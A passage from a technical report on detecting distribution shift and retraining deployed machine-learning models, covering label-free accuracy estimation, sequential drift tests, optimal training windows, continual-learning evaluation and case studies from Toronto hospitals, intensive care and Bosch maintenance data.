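After the change, the unlabelled data are identical in all three situations. Working out which one has occurred requires outside knowledge, such as news of an epidemic or of the medicine.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

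Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X). Any method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore depends on such assumptions, whether or not its designers state them.

The simplest method estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence. If the model assigns an average probability of 90% to its chosen answers, the estimated accuracy is 90%. This works when the model is well calibrated, but neural networks that are well calibrated on their training distribution are often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data.

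Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, instead uses a threshold. Suppose a model gets 90% of its labelled validation cases right. The operator finds the confidence level that 90% of the validation cases exceed, say 0.72. If only 84% of the new, unlabelled cases exceed 0.72, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 84%. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

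The benchmarks suit the method, though, because in many of them the inputs changed much more than the relation between inputs and answers. A blurred photograph of a cat, for example, should still be labelled "cat". In fraud detection that relation can change, because fraudsters may learn to imitate ordinary purchases. The model would then give wrong answers with high confidence, and its estimated accuracy could stay high while its actual accuracy fell.

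A few labels from the current period can correct such errors. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) starts from the model's average confidence on many unlabelled cases and adjusts it using a small labelled sample. For example, suppose the confidence averages 91% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 labelled cases, it averages 90%, but the model gets only 84% of them right. The simplest correction subtracts this six-point gap from 91%, giving an estimated accuracy of 85%. The 200 cases have to be a random sample of current cases. If they include only loans that a bank approved or patients whom a doctor chose to test, the correction can be biased.

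### Testing every day

A deployed model needs repeated testing, which makes false alarms more likely. A daily test at the 1% level has a 1% chance of raising an alarm on each day without a real change. Over a year without real change, this gives 3.65 false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 97%. Overlapping windows make the tests dependent, so false alarms tend to cluster. With a 14-day window that moves forward one day at a time, one odd batch of patients can set off alarms for several days in a row, although the expected number of false-alarm days over the year is still 3.65.

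The operator could apply a Bonferroni correction to the whole year and run each test at a level of about 0.003%. This would keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 1%, but the test would miss many real changes, and the correction would have to start again the following year. Sequential tests instead use confidence bounds that hold simultaneously over the entire monitoring period, so the limit on false alarms applies however often the operator looks. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops a method of this kind for detecting label shift as unlabelled cases arrive.

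### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Sequential tests limit alarms caused by chance, but they don't limit alarms about real changes that do no damage. Several newer methods therefore try to raise an alarm only when the model has got worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that pushes the model's average loss too far above its normal level.

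When labels are available immediately, the operator can calculate this loss directly. For cases without labels, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. The method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates likely large errors from the rest. After deployment, it tracks the share of cases with predicted errors above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share clearly exceeds the normal share plus a tolerance.

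The second model can predict errors poorly and still be useful, because it only has to rank large errors above small ones. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on data that lacked most examples of certain groups, then gradually added those groups back. The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still picked out 40% to 90% of the large ones. Usually less than a quarter of the cases they picked were false alarms, though in some trials the share reached 40%.

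The limit on false alarms holds only if the second model does not mistake small errors for large ones more often after deployment. The test can also miss a harmful shift if P(Y|X) changes and the inputs do not, because the predicted errors stay the same. The test uses the average since deployment, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm, as it does with DDM. Suppose the share of large errors is 10% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the average crosses the limit only after another 2,500 cases, even if the second model makes no mistakes.

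*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a test based on disagreement between models. If several plausible models start to give different answers from the deployed one on new cases, the deployed model's answers on those cases are less trustworthy. The paper proves that the test detects harmful shifts and tends to ignore harmless ones, but the proof holds only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

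A model's confidence can also serve as a second check. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies large pretrained models for tabular data, found that its shift test gave false alarms on harmless shifts in four datasets, including bank marketing records and hospital readmissions of diabetes patients. The paper proposes raising an alarm only if the model's confidence has also dropped. This extra condition cannot add false alarms, and the combined test still caught every harmful shift in the CivilComments and Covertype datasets. But if a model stays confident while it is wrong, the combined test would miss a harmful shift that the shift test alone had caught.

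*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the observed shift in older, labelled data. For instance, if a fault has blanked a third of the values in one column, an operator can blank a third of them in the old data and measure how much accuracy falls. The operator must first work out whether the gaps come from a fault or from a real change in the population, because the same gaps can have different effects depending on their cause. In tests on real data with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. However, the old labels reflect the old relation between inputs and answers, so the method cannot measure the effect of concept drift.

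### Experiments with late and missing labels

The broadest recent test of detectors under these conditions is *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, an experimental survey by Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waikato and two other universities. They ran 16 detector set-ups on seven kinds of artificial stream, each with 100,000 cases and four drifts, either abrupt or spread over 500 cases. They removed 95% to 99% of the labels in one experiment and delayed all labels by 1,000 to 10,000 cases in another. They repeated each setting 30 times and concentrated on the hardest settings. The model, a Hoeffding tree in the classification tests, restarted from scratch after every alarm.

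Delayed labels can lower a model's accuracy. In a preliminary example with ADWIN as the drift detector, accuracy over a stream with four abrupt drifts was 81.1% when labels arrived immediately and 66.3% when they arrived late.

When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, most error-based detectors still found the abrupt drifts. On three of the seven streams, HDDM_W, which compares weighted averages of recent errors, typically raised exactly four alarms, each about 10,010 cases after a drift and so only about 10 cases after the first relevant labels arrived. But the streams changed every 20,000 cases, so half of each period had passed before the alarm.

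Other detectors gave far too many alarms. A Wilcoxon rank-sum test typically raised about 1,600 to 2,600 per stream. It used windows of only ten cases and a 5% threshold, and repeating such a test so often is likely to produce many false alarms.

Alencar and colleagues conclude that detectors also give many false alarms when 99% of the labels are missing. Their counts probably overstate this. On one stream with four abrupt drifts, DDM typically found all four but registered about 380 alarms. Such a stream has only about 1,000 labels, and DDM needs at least 30 after each restart, so it could have raised at most 33 separate alarms. The software may have counted each alarm again for every unlabelled case until the next label arrived. Labels were 100 cases apart on average, so four alarms would have been counted about 400 times. The missed drifts are more convincing evidence that scarce labels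 impair detection. DDM and ADWIN typically found none of the abrupt drifts on three of the seven streams, but on only one stream when all the labels were present but arrived 10,000 cases late.

Two of the set-ups can work without labels, and both did badly. One is an ensemble that monitors each input separately. The other, STUDD, trains a second model to imitate the deployed one and monitors how often they disagree. With 99% of labels missing, STUDD typically found no abrupt drifts on any stream. Several streams create drift by switching the rule that assigns the labels, which probably left these methods with little to detect.

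Where such drift is likely, an operator may do better to pay to have a small random sample labelled promptly. In the earlier DDM example, where the error rate doubled after 1,000 cases without drift, it took 239 more labelled cases to trigger the alarm. If experts labelled 50 random cases a day, the alarm would come in about five days, even if the ordinary labels were still months away.

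## Why continual training over-fits recent data

After an alarm, an operator has to decide how much past data to retrain on. A short window gives the model few cases to learn from, while a long one includes outdated records. The trade-off is easiest to see with a model that estimates a single number.

### How long the training window should be

Suppose a hospital estimates its current infection rate by averaging over its last w patients. Part of the error is chance. If s² is the variance of a single case, the average of w independent cases has a variance of s²/w. For a rate p, s² equals p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when the rate is 10%. The rest of the error comes from delay. If the true rate rises by v with each patient, the average patient in the window arrived about w/2 patients ago, when the rate was lower by vw/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

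s²/w + (vw/2)²

A longer window reduces the error from chance and increases the error from delay. Setting the derivative to zero gives −s²/w² + v²w/2 = 0, so the best window is

w = (2s²/v²)^(1/3)

If the rate is near 10% and rises by one percentage point per 1,000 patients, v is 0.00001 and the best window is about 1,200 patients. The table compares this window with windows of other lengths.

| Window (patients) | Typical error from chance (points) | Error from delay (points) | Squared error relative to the best window |
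|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 8.1 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,200 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2,400 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

With a window of 100, the squared error is about eight times the minimum, and nearly all of it comes from chance. This is the simplest form of over-fitting to recent data, since the estimate follows whatever happened to the last 100 patients. With a window of 5,000, nearly all the error comes from delay. Williams and colleagues suspected this problem at the Australian hospital where they retrained on all the data collected so far. Between these extremes, a window half or twice the best length raises the typical error by only 20% to 30%. The best length also changes slowly with the speed of the drift. If the rate rose ten times as fast, the best window would still be about 260 patients.

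A real model estimates many numbers from the same cases, so it needs a longer window. In a linear regression with k coefficients, the squared error from chance is roughly k times as large. If the error from delay is the same as before, the best window is k^(1/3) times as long. With 50 coefficients, that is about 4,500 patients instead of 1,200.

Small groups need longer windows too. If the hospital wants to estimate the infection rate of a group that makes up 5% of its patients, a window of 1,200 patients contains only about 60 from that group. The best window for the group is about 3,300 patients, assuming that its rate drifts at the same speed. An operator who chooses the window that works best on average will therefore tend to over-fit on rare diseases and minorities.

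The formula requires v, which operators rarely know, and the window contains too little data to estimate it. If an operator fits a straight line to the outcomes in a window of the best length, the standard error of the slope is √6 · v, or about 2.4 times the drift itself. In the example, the operator would need outcomes from about 3,500 patients for the expected slope to be twice its standard error. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) gives three reasons why it is hard to decide when to retrain: the shift is unknown, operators have few examples to go on, and the cost of retraining is hard to weigh against the harm from poor performance.

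Developers can save energy by retraining on a short window of data. In the experiments in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), retraining on only the most recent data used up to 25% less energy than retraining on all the data.

### Weighting recent cases more heavily

Many online learners have no fixed window. They move their estimate a small step α towards each new case x_t:

p̂_t = (1 − α) · p̂_(t−1) + α · x_t

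A case from k steps ago then has a weight of α(1 − α)^k, so old cases fade out gradually. The average age of the data is about 1/α cases, and the squared error is about

s²α/2 + (v/α)²

The squared error is lowest at α = (4v²/s²)^(1/3). In the infection example, this α is about 0.0016, giving an average case age of about 610 cases. The best fixed window has the same average age and the same squared error. Exponential weighting removes the sharp cut-off between old and new data, but reducing the error from chance still increases the error from delay.

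The step size has a similar effect in a neural network that trains on each new batch. Large steps make the network fit the latest batch closely, including patterns that arose by chance, while small steps make it adapt too slowly when the data change.

### Sudden and seasonal changes

The formula assumes a steady drift, but many changes are sudden. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) cite a hospital dataset in which the AUROC of models that predicted death fell suddenly in 2008, when the hospital changed its electronic records system. After such a change, the best window starts at the change, but at first it contains almost no data.

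If a rate jumps by d, the old estimate has a squared error of about d², while an estimate from n new cases has a squared error of about s²/n, where s² is the variance of a single case. The new estimate is better only once n exceeds s²/d². That threshold is 16 cases for a jump from 10% to 20%, but about 260 for a jump from 10% to 12%. A model with 50 coefficients would need roughly 50 times as many, or about 800 cases even for the larger jump. In the earlier DDM example, the error rate doubled and the detector left only 134 cases for retraining.

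Recurring drift is a harder problem, because no single window works well. Suppose the infection rate is 15% for 5,000 patients each winter and 5% for 5,000 patients each summer. A window of the last 10,000 patients always covers one full year, so its estimate is always 10%, which is five points off in both seasons. The estimate from a short window changes with the seasons, but only after each one has begun. The best compromise is a window of about 360 patients, with a typical error of 2.2 points. If the hospital instead used last winter's patients in winter and last summer's in summer, the typical error would be about 0.4 points. No window that ends today can do this, because any window that includes last winter also includes the summer in between.

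### When neighbouring cases share a label

The analysis so far assumes that cases are independent, but in practice neighbouring cases often have the same label. A tourist uploads several photographs of the same cathedral, and a hospital model that runs daily scores the same patient many times. If labels come in runs of six, a window of 1,200 cases contains only 200 independent ones. In the infection example, the best window would grow to about 2,200 cases.

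Runs of cases with the same label also distort the scores of continual learners. In test-then-train scoring, the model predicts each case's label just after training on the case before it. If the two cases usually share a label, a model can score well by repeating the previous label. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, measured how well this works on two large streams of photographs in their real order. CGLM has about 460,000 pictures of 10,788 landmarks from Wikimedia Commons. CLOC has 39 million pictures from Flickr, and the model must choose which of about 700 regions each one comes from.

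A "blind" classifier predicts the most common label among the last few, without using the picture. On CGLM it worked best with only the latest label and got 50% of the answers right, compared with 0.01% for random guessing, so runs of the same landmark averaged about two pictures. On CLOC it used the last ten labels and scored 17%, compared with 2% for the random baseline.

A neural network can also achieve high accuracy on the next few samples, known as online accuracy, by fitting only the latest data. Hammoud and colleagues took a network pretrained on Instagram pictures, froze everything except its final layer and trained that layer only on the latest images. This method, which they called OverAdapt, reached 82% online accuracy on the CGLM dataset, more than 30 points above the best existing method. When they tested it at the end of the stream on held-out images from the whole period,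 its accuracy was only 5%. On the CLOC dataset, its online accuracy was 27% and its held-out accuracy was 1%.

The choice of training images caused most of this. The table compares two versions in which the whole network was free to change.

| Images used for each update | CGLM, next samples | CGLM, whole period | CLOC, next samples | CLOC, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest images | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
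| A random sample of all past images | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

By online accuracy, the network trained on the latest images looks far better, although it has learned little that applies to other images.

To expose such models, Hammoud and colleagues proposed near-future accuracy. Instead of the next case, they test the model on a case S steps further on:

a_t = 1 if f_t(x_(t+1+S)) = y_(t+1+S), and 0 otherwise

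Here f_t is the model after its update at step t, and the score is the average of a_t over the stream. They used the smallest S at which the blind classifier did no better than chance, so that the data would have as little time as possible to drift. This was 256 images on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. On this measure, the networks trained on the latest images scored about 70 points lower than before on CGLM and at least 20 points lower on CLOC. The networks trained on random past images scored about the same as before, well above the others.

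The runs are real, so a deployed system can reasonably use them if the correct label for each case arrives before the next case. But if labels arrive S cases late, the model has to predict each new case without the S labels before it, so its accuracy is exactly the near-future accuracy. A high score on the next case is therefore of little use for a loan or hospital model with a long label delay.

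Drift in the data within 16,384 images could also have contributed to the lower score, but the steady scores of the networks trained on random past images suggest that this effect was small.

Hammoud and colleagues used the new measure to compare five methods. With several updates per batch, CosineFC did best, scoring 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC, although it came from ordinary continual learning and was not designed for fast adaptation. With only one update per batch, the best method on CGLM was ACM, which scored 29%. ACM compares each new image with stored ones and does not train a network. In these tests, methods that kept more of what they had learned also tended to do better on new images, so remembering and adapting conflicted less than they had appeared to when judged by online accuracy.

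Later work has repeated the point but has not always adopted the new measure. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), a survey, lists near-future accuracy among the measures for online learning. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) repeats the warning about bursts of similar pictures but still reports online accuracy. It also describes a case where real drift reduced accuracy. An online classifier of school portraits got worse in the years when many male pupils began to wear afros or long hair. This happened whether labels arrived promptly or late, but the classifier took longer to recover when they arrived later. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) identifies another source of unreliable scores, the way researchers divide a stream into separate tasks.

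### Patterns that hold only for a while

A model can also over-fit recent data by relying on the wrong input features. *Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cars from bikes while all the available cars are red and all the bikes are white. Colour separates the two perfectly until a white car arrives. Lesort calls colour a "local spurious feature" because it predicts the label in the current data but not in the stream as a whole.

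One experiment trained networks to sort small pictures into two groups, one mostly vehicles and the other animals. A tiny coloured square was added to the training images, with one colour for each group, and the colours changed in each of ten successive tasks. The test images had no squares. When every training image had a square, the methods tested averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 97% for a network trained on unmarked images. When at most three quarters of the images had squares, ordinary continued training was among the best methods. A misleading pattern therefore seems to do the most damage when it has no exceptions in the training window, which is more likely if the window is short.

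Lesort also tested whether such patterns can reduce accuracy without any forgetting. He divided image collections into five tasks, each with its own classes, and trained a separate final layer for each task on top of a frozen network. He froze each final layer after its task so that later training could not change it. The classifiers did well when choosing among the classes of one task, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to choose among all the classes. Choosing among more classes is harder, but a simple method that only averages the examples of each class lost much less accuracy.

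These results show that falling accuracy in continual learning is not always caused by forgetting, but they are weaker evidence that the models had learned accidental patterns in the data. A feature that reliably separates cats from dogs may not separate cats from lorries, which the model had never had to do. Replay, which mixes stored older examples into each update, can help in both cases because the model then has to separate old classes from new ones.

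### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues show how these problems appear in a realistic setting, using data from 143,049 patients who spent at least a day on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a recurrent neural network, processed each patient's records as a sequence of days. Every 24 hours, it used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports, to estimate the patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

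Subasri and colleagues chose a detector that applied MMD to the model's outputs because it did best on artificial shifts made by adding noise or swapping inputs. They ran it daily on the previous 14 days of data, a length they chose partly because the average stay was just under two weeks.

The detector found no shift after the troponin upgrade, but it found one after the fall in D-dimer tests and another after a fall in tests for BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, at the same hospital. One fall came in 2015 and the other in 2018, but the article is inconsistent about which came first. The detector did not flag the pandemic as a whole as a shift, although the daily checks found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

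After doctors began ordering fewer BNP tests, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After they began ordering fewer D-dimer tests, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and by 0.11 for those with tumours. Some of these groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a change in how often doctors order a test can matter more than a change in the test itself.

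The article does not establish why updates triggered by a detected shift did better than scheduled ones, but the scheduled updates came every 7 to 60 days, and the shorter intervals provided little data to learn from. In *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, the 2023 preprint of the study, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues list 14,838 admissions that ended in death. That averages about 27 deaths a week across all seven hospitals, while a network of the size given in the article has roughly 240,000 parameters. Daily scoring produces several training examples per patient, but most share a label and so add little independent evidence. Subasri and colleagues also appear to have tuned the triggered updates on the same 18 months used for the comparison, which would favour those updates.

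The article gives the best setting as an update every 120 days with data from the previous 60 days. This may misdescribe the experiment, because the longest update interval the team lists is 60 days, and 120 days is one of the amounts of training data they tried. In the preprint, Subasri and colleagues describe the 60 days as an allowance for late labels. They found that performance held up with training data up to 60 days old. The best update may therefore have used 120 days of data that ended about 60 days before it.

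The preprint also reports that more training data helped at first, but that performance fell as the window grew beyond about 180 days. The formula for the best window predicts this pattern, because results from a short window depend too much on chance and a long window responds too slowly to change.

The article warns that "longer training periods" caused forgetting and over-fitting. In the corresponding experiment in the preprint, the team varied the number of epochs, meaning how many times the model goes through the same data during an update, rather than the length of the data window. They tried 1, 5 and 10 epochs, and with more epochs the model over-fitted and got worse over time. The problem was therefore too much training on one batch of recent patients, and a longer window would probably have reduced it. The team also tried updating only on patients whose outcomes the model had predicted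 correctly, or only on those it had flagged, and both worked less well than using all patients.

The implausible gain of 0.44 in AUROC over a locked model may come from a misplaced decimal point, since the gains the article reports from training on different groups of hospitals were only 0.04 to 0.05.

Those cross-hospital experiments show that a model can over-fit a group of hospitals, just as it can over-fit a period of time. Five of the seven hospitals were academic hospitals in the city centre, and two were community hospitals in the suburbs. In the preprint, a model trained at the academic hospitals lost about 0.01 in AUROC when the team tested it at the community hospitals, while a model trained at the community hospitals lost about 0.04 at the academic hospitals. Community hospitals admitted more patients from nursing homes, which may explain part of the difference. When the team added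 diagnosis codes to the inputs, the larger loss shrank to about 0.01, but according to the article, the codes also widened performance gaps between groups of patients.

Even among the academic hospitals, similar patients could have very different outcomes. In the preprint, 27% of admissions for palliative care at hospital 2 ended in death, compared with 86% at hospital 3. Hospital 2 had a wing for veterans, where palliative patients were less likely to die during their stay. The best model for hospital 2 was trained without any data from hospital 3.

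Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both community and academic hospitals. Training only on community data raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the difference between the two gains is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Further training on one kind of hospital had a more consistent effect. As the team fine-tuned the model on more community data, its performance at the academic hospitals steadily declined.

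## Learning new data without losing the old

Retraining from scratch on all the records would prevent the kind of loss the Toronto team saw when it fine-tuned its model, but an operator may lack the right to keep the records or the computing power to reprocess them at every update. The operator can instead keep a small sample of old cases, limit how much the parameters change, or keep older versions of the model.

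### Replay from a stored sample

Replay mixes stored older cases into each update. The model, whose parameters are written θ, minimizes

L(θ) = average loss on the new cases + average loss on the stored cases

The two averages count equally, so 500 stored cases can balance 50,000 new ones.

The usual way to choose the stored cases is reservoir sampling. If the memory has room for m cases, the first m fill it. After that, the nth case enters with probability m/n and replaces a random stored case. Every case seen so far therefore has the same chance of being in the memory. With room for 500 cases and a history of 100,000, that chance is 0.5%. If 200 of the 100,000 cases were patients with a rare disease, the memory would contain on average one of them, so an operator who cares about rare diseases has to reserve places for such cases.

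Training on stored old cases along with the new data makes each update take longer. If only a few cases are stored, the model can over-fit to them, since it sees them at every update and may memorize them. In medicine, the main obstacle is often privacy. Armstrong and Clifton, in *Continual learning of longitudinal health records* (2022), point out that storing patient data or sharing them between hospitals may require legal agreements and ethical approval.

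Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, avoid storing old examples by reconstructing them from the network itself. Training tends to push a network towards the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. The parameters then depend on the training examples nearest that boundary, so a search can find inputs that would have produced those parameters. The system then replays these inputs. They report large gains on public image collections and on machine data from the engineering company Bosch. The method also suggests that deleting the original records may not remove all trace of them from a model.

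### Penalties on important parameters

Penalty methods need no old cases once training on them has finished. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a term to the loss that grows as parameters move away from their old values:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)², summed over all parameters i

L_new is the average loss on the new cases, θ*_i is the value of parameter i before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how important parameter i was for the old cases. To calculate it, the system measures how much a small change in the parameter would alter the log-probability of the answer in each old case, then averages the squares of these values.

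Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and the loss on the new data is (θ − 1)²/2, which alone would move it to 1. If λF is 9, the combined loss is lowest at θ = 0.1, so the parameter hardly moves. If λF is 0.1, the parameter moves to 0.91.

The method stores two numbers per parameter, or about two megabytes for a network the size of the Toronto model. But the penalty approximates the old loss well only near the old parameter values. It also treats each parameter separately, so it can miss combinations of parameters that matter together. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) describes a more general penalty that uses a matrix, which can give extra weight to such combinations.

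Penalties also accumulate. If each of ten updates adds 1 to λF in the example, the next update can move the parameter only an eleventh of the way to its new value. A weaker penalty lets the parameter move further, but the model forgets more.

### Ensembles and slow copies

An ensemble can preserve old knowledge by keeping models trained on earlier data. The operator trains a new member on each period's data, weights the members by their recent accuracy and drops the weakest when the ensemble gets too large. This suits recurring drift, because a model trained last winter can receive a high weight again the next winter.

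The weighting rule determines how strongly an ensemble favors the more accurate model. Suppose that in the last 100 winter cases the winter model made 10 mistakes and the summer model made 20. Weights proportional to accuracy would give the winter model only 53% of the vote. Halving a model's weight after each mistake would give the winter model about 1,000 times the weight of the summer model. However, the ensemble would also react more strongly to chance runs of mistakes.

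Each model in an ensemble adds computation to every prediction, and the ensemble can't reweight its models until labels arrive, which may be late. When the relation between inputs and labels changes to one the ensemble has never seen, none of the old models has learned it, and the new model has few examples to learn from. Still, ensembles did far better than single models in Khan and Sadaoui's comparison of drift detectors.

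A cheaper option is to pair a fast model, which trains on every batch, with a slow copy that moves a small step a towards it after each update:

θ_slow = (1 − a) · θ_slow + a · θ_fast

The slow copy filters out temporary changes but responds late to lasting ones. Suppose a is 0.001 and an unusual week shifts one of the fast model's parameters by 1 for 50 updates. The same parameter in the slow copy moves by only 0.05. If the shift is permanent, the slow copy covers 63% of the distance after 1,000 updates and 95% after 3,000.

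CLS-ER combines replay with slow copies of the model, which discourage the fast model from changing its answers on stored cases. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025). With 5,000 stored images and no drift, it reached 32.8% accuracy, compared with 22.9% for plain replay. After four drifts, most of this advantage had disappeared, with scores of 12.8% and 11.0%.

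Another approach is to freeze most of a network and train only a small part. This protects the frozen part, but the trainable part can still over-fit, as happened with Hammoud and colleagues' OverAdapt.

### When stored examples are out of date

These remedies can all preserve knowledge that is no longer correct. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish changes that add new kinds of case, where a model should keep its earlier knowledge, from changes that give old cases a different answer, where it should drop whatever the new data contradict. They argue that continual learning research has concentrated on keeping knowledge, while data stream research has concentrated on adapting quickly, even if the model must later relearn what it discarded.

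In the earlier hypertension example, suppose the new guideline lowers the threshold from a blood pressure of 140 to 130. Patients with a reading of 135 are labeled "healthy" in the stored cases but "hypertension" in the new ones. If such patients are equally common in both sets and replay gives the sets equal weight, a flexible model will learn to give them a 50% probability of hypertension. Longer training won't help, because the labels in the two sets contradict each other.

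Reservoir sampling removes outdated cases from the memory slowly. If the system has seen n cases when a change happens, the expected share of older cases in the memory after k more is n/(n + k). For example, if a guideline changes after 100,000 patients, about 91% of the memory is expected to be outdated after another 10,000, regardless of the memory's size.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning Under Concept Drift*, studied this problem with users whose preferences change. Their method groups stored examples into clusters and tracks them, so it can relabel, split or forget a cluster without a separate drift detector. Ashrafee and colleagues object that relabelling old examples may not help when the new ones look different, and that the old ones still take up space.

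Their own method, adaptive memory realignment (AMR), replaces the old examples instead. It checks each class that reappears in the new data. A fixed, pretrained network assigns probabilities p_k to the possible classes of each image, and the method calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

U(x) = −Σ p_k · log p_k, summed over all classes k

The entropy of the network's prediction is low when the network assigns most of the probability to one class and high when it spreads the probability across several. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the entropies of the stored examples of a class with those of the new examples. If they differ significantly at the 5% level, the method replaces all stored examples of that class with new labelled ones. Classes without detected drift keep their stored examples. The model then trains on the new data and the updated memory.

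Ashrafee and colleagues tested AMR on several image collections. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the ten classes two at a time. At one or two points, strong image transformations changed the appearance of earlier classes. The table shows final accuracy for plain replay. "Full relearning" means retraining on a full set of newly labelled images of the changed classes, not on all old and new data.

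| Stored images | Drifts | No adaptation | AMR | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 32% | 52% | 56% |
| 500 | 2 | 29% | 49% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 48% | 74% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 36% | 65% | 63% |

AMR came close to full relearning with far fewer labels. Refilling a 500-image memory takes at most 500 labelled images, while full relearning uses about 5,000 for each changed class.

The unadapted model lost more accuracy when it had a larger memory. After one drift, its accuracy fell from 66% to 48% with 5,000 stored images and from 34% to 32% with 500. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large memory reinforces outdated features. But the model with the small memory also had much less accuracy to lose, and the model with the large memory was still more accurate after the drift.

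The comparison does not isolate the benefit of deleting old examples. With 5,000 stored images, AMR scored 74% after one drift, higher than the 66% plain replay scored with no drift, probably because the new examples also refreshed classes the model had begun to forget. Testing a version that adds the new images but keeps the old ones would show how much the deletion contributed.

Unlike the drift in the hypertension example, the transformations in these tests changed how a class looked but not its label, so an old picture of a cat was still correctly labeled "cat". In this report's terms, that is closer to covariate shift than to concept drift. The results show that AMR can restore accuracy when old examples no longer resemble current ones, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle contradictory labels.

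AMR might still detect the hypertension change, because the patients in each class would be different. But it compares cases class by class, so it can't run until some labels have arrived, and it would miss a change that left the entropies the same. If it did detect the change, it would delete every stored record of a healthy patient, including those with a reading of 110 whose label was still correct. Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge that AMR is insensitive to some shifts and loses useful examples, and they expect gradual drift to cause delayed or excessive reactions.

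AMR also needs enough stored examples. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a memory of 500 images holds only two or three per class. With plain replay and two drifts, accuracy was about 6% with or without AMR. With SER, a stronger replay method, adding AMR reduced accuracy from 10.7% to 7.3%.

### Intensive care: many hospitals in sequence

An earlier test shows that forgetting is hard to prevent over a long series of updates. Armstrong and Clifton used two public databases of intensive-care patients to train networks to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of hourly records. They divided the patients by season, region, hospital, age, ethnicity or type of ward, and trained the networks on one group after another. Replay methods could store 256 examples from each group. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals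 predicted correctly. Chance gives a score of 50%.

With only a few groups, penalty methods did about as well as replay or better. Over a long series of hospitals, they did no better than plain fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting. Armstrong and Clifton conclude that only replay-based methods stayed stable in the long run, but their scores after 35 hospitals support a narrower conclusion.

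| Training method | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Simple feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 56.0% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| GEM | 54.0% | 55.5% | 58.1% |
| Simple replay | 52.8% | 52.9% | 52.7% |
| EWC | 51.9% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.2% | 52.0% | 52.5% |

Only Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) clearly beat fine-tuning. GEM checks whether an update would increase the loss on stored examples from any earlier group and, if so, adjusts the update's direction to avoid this. Simple replay, which just mixes the stored examples into training, was within one percentage point of fine-tuning on all three networks. All the scores were low, so even the best method was of doubtful clinical use.

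The long series moved from hospital to hospital rather than year to year, so it tested adaptation to new places more than to changes over time. In the test with four seasons, fine-tuning scored about 67% to 68% on these three types of network, compared with 64% to 66% for training on all data so far. This does not necessarily show that fine-tuning is better, because Armstrong and Clifton chose general settings, such as the learning rate, for fine-tuning alone and then used them for every method.

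### Bosch: new products alongside old ones

A factory that still makes its older products has a stronger reason to prevent forgetting. Feuerriegel (2026) studied this problem in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, using five years of Bosch maintenance data on 25 product configurations. As each new configuration entered production, the model had to learn from the new data while still making good predictions for earlier configurations. The machines produced so much sensor data that keeping all of it and repeatedly retraining on it was often impractical.

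The study combined continual learning with robust optimization, which chooses maintenance decisions that still work reasonably well when predictions are wrong. It compared continual learning methods with fine-tuning, online learning, methods that adapt a model from one setting to another, and separate models for each configuration. Compared with the baselines, the continual learning methods predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

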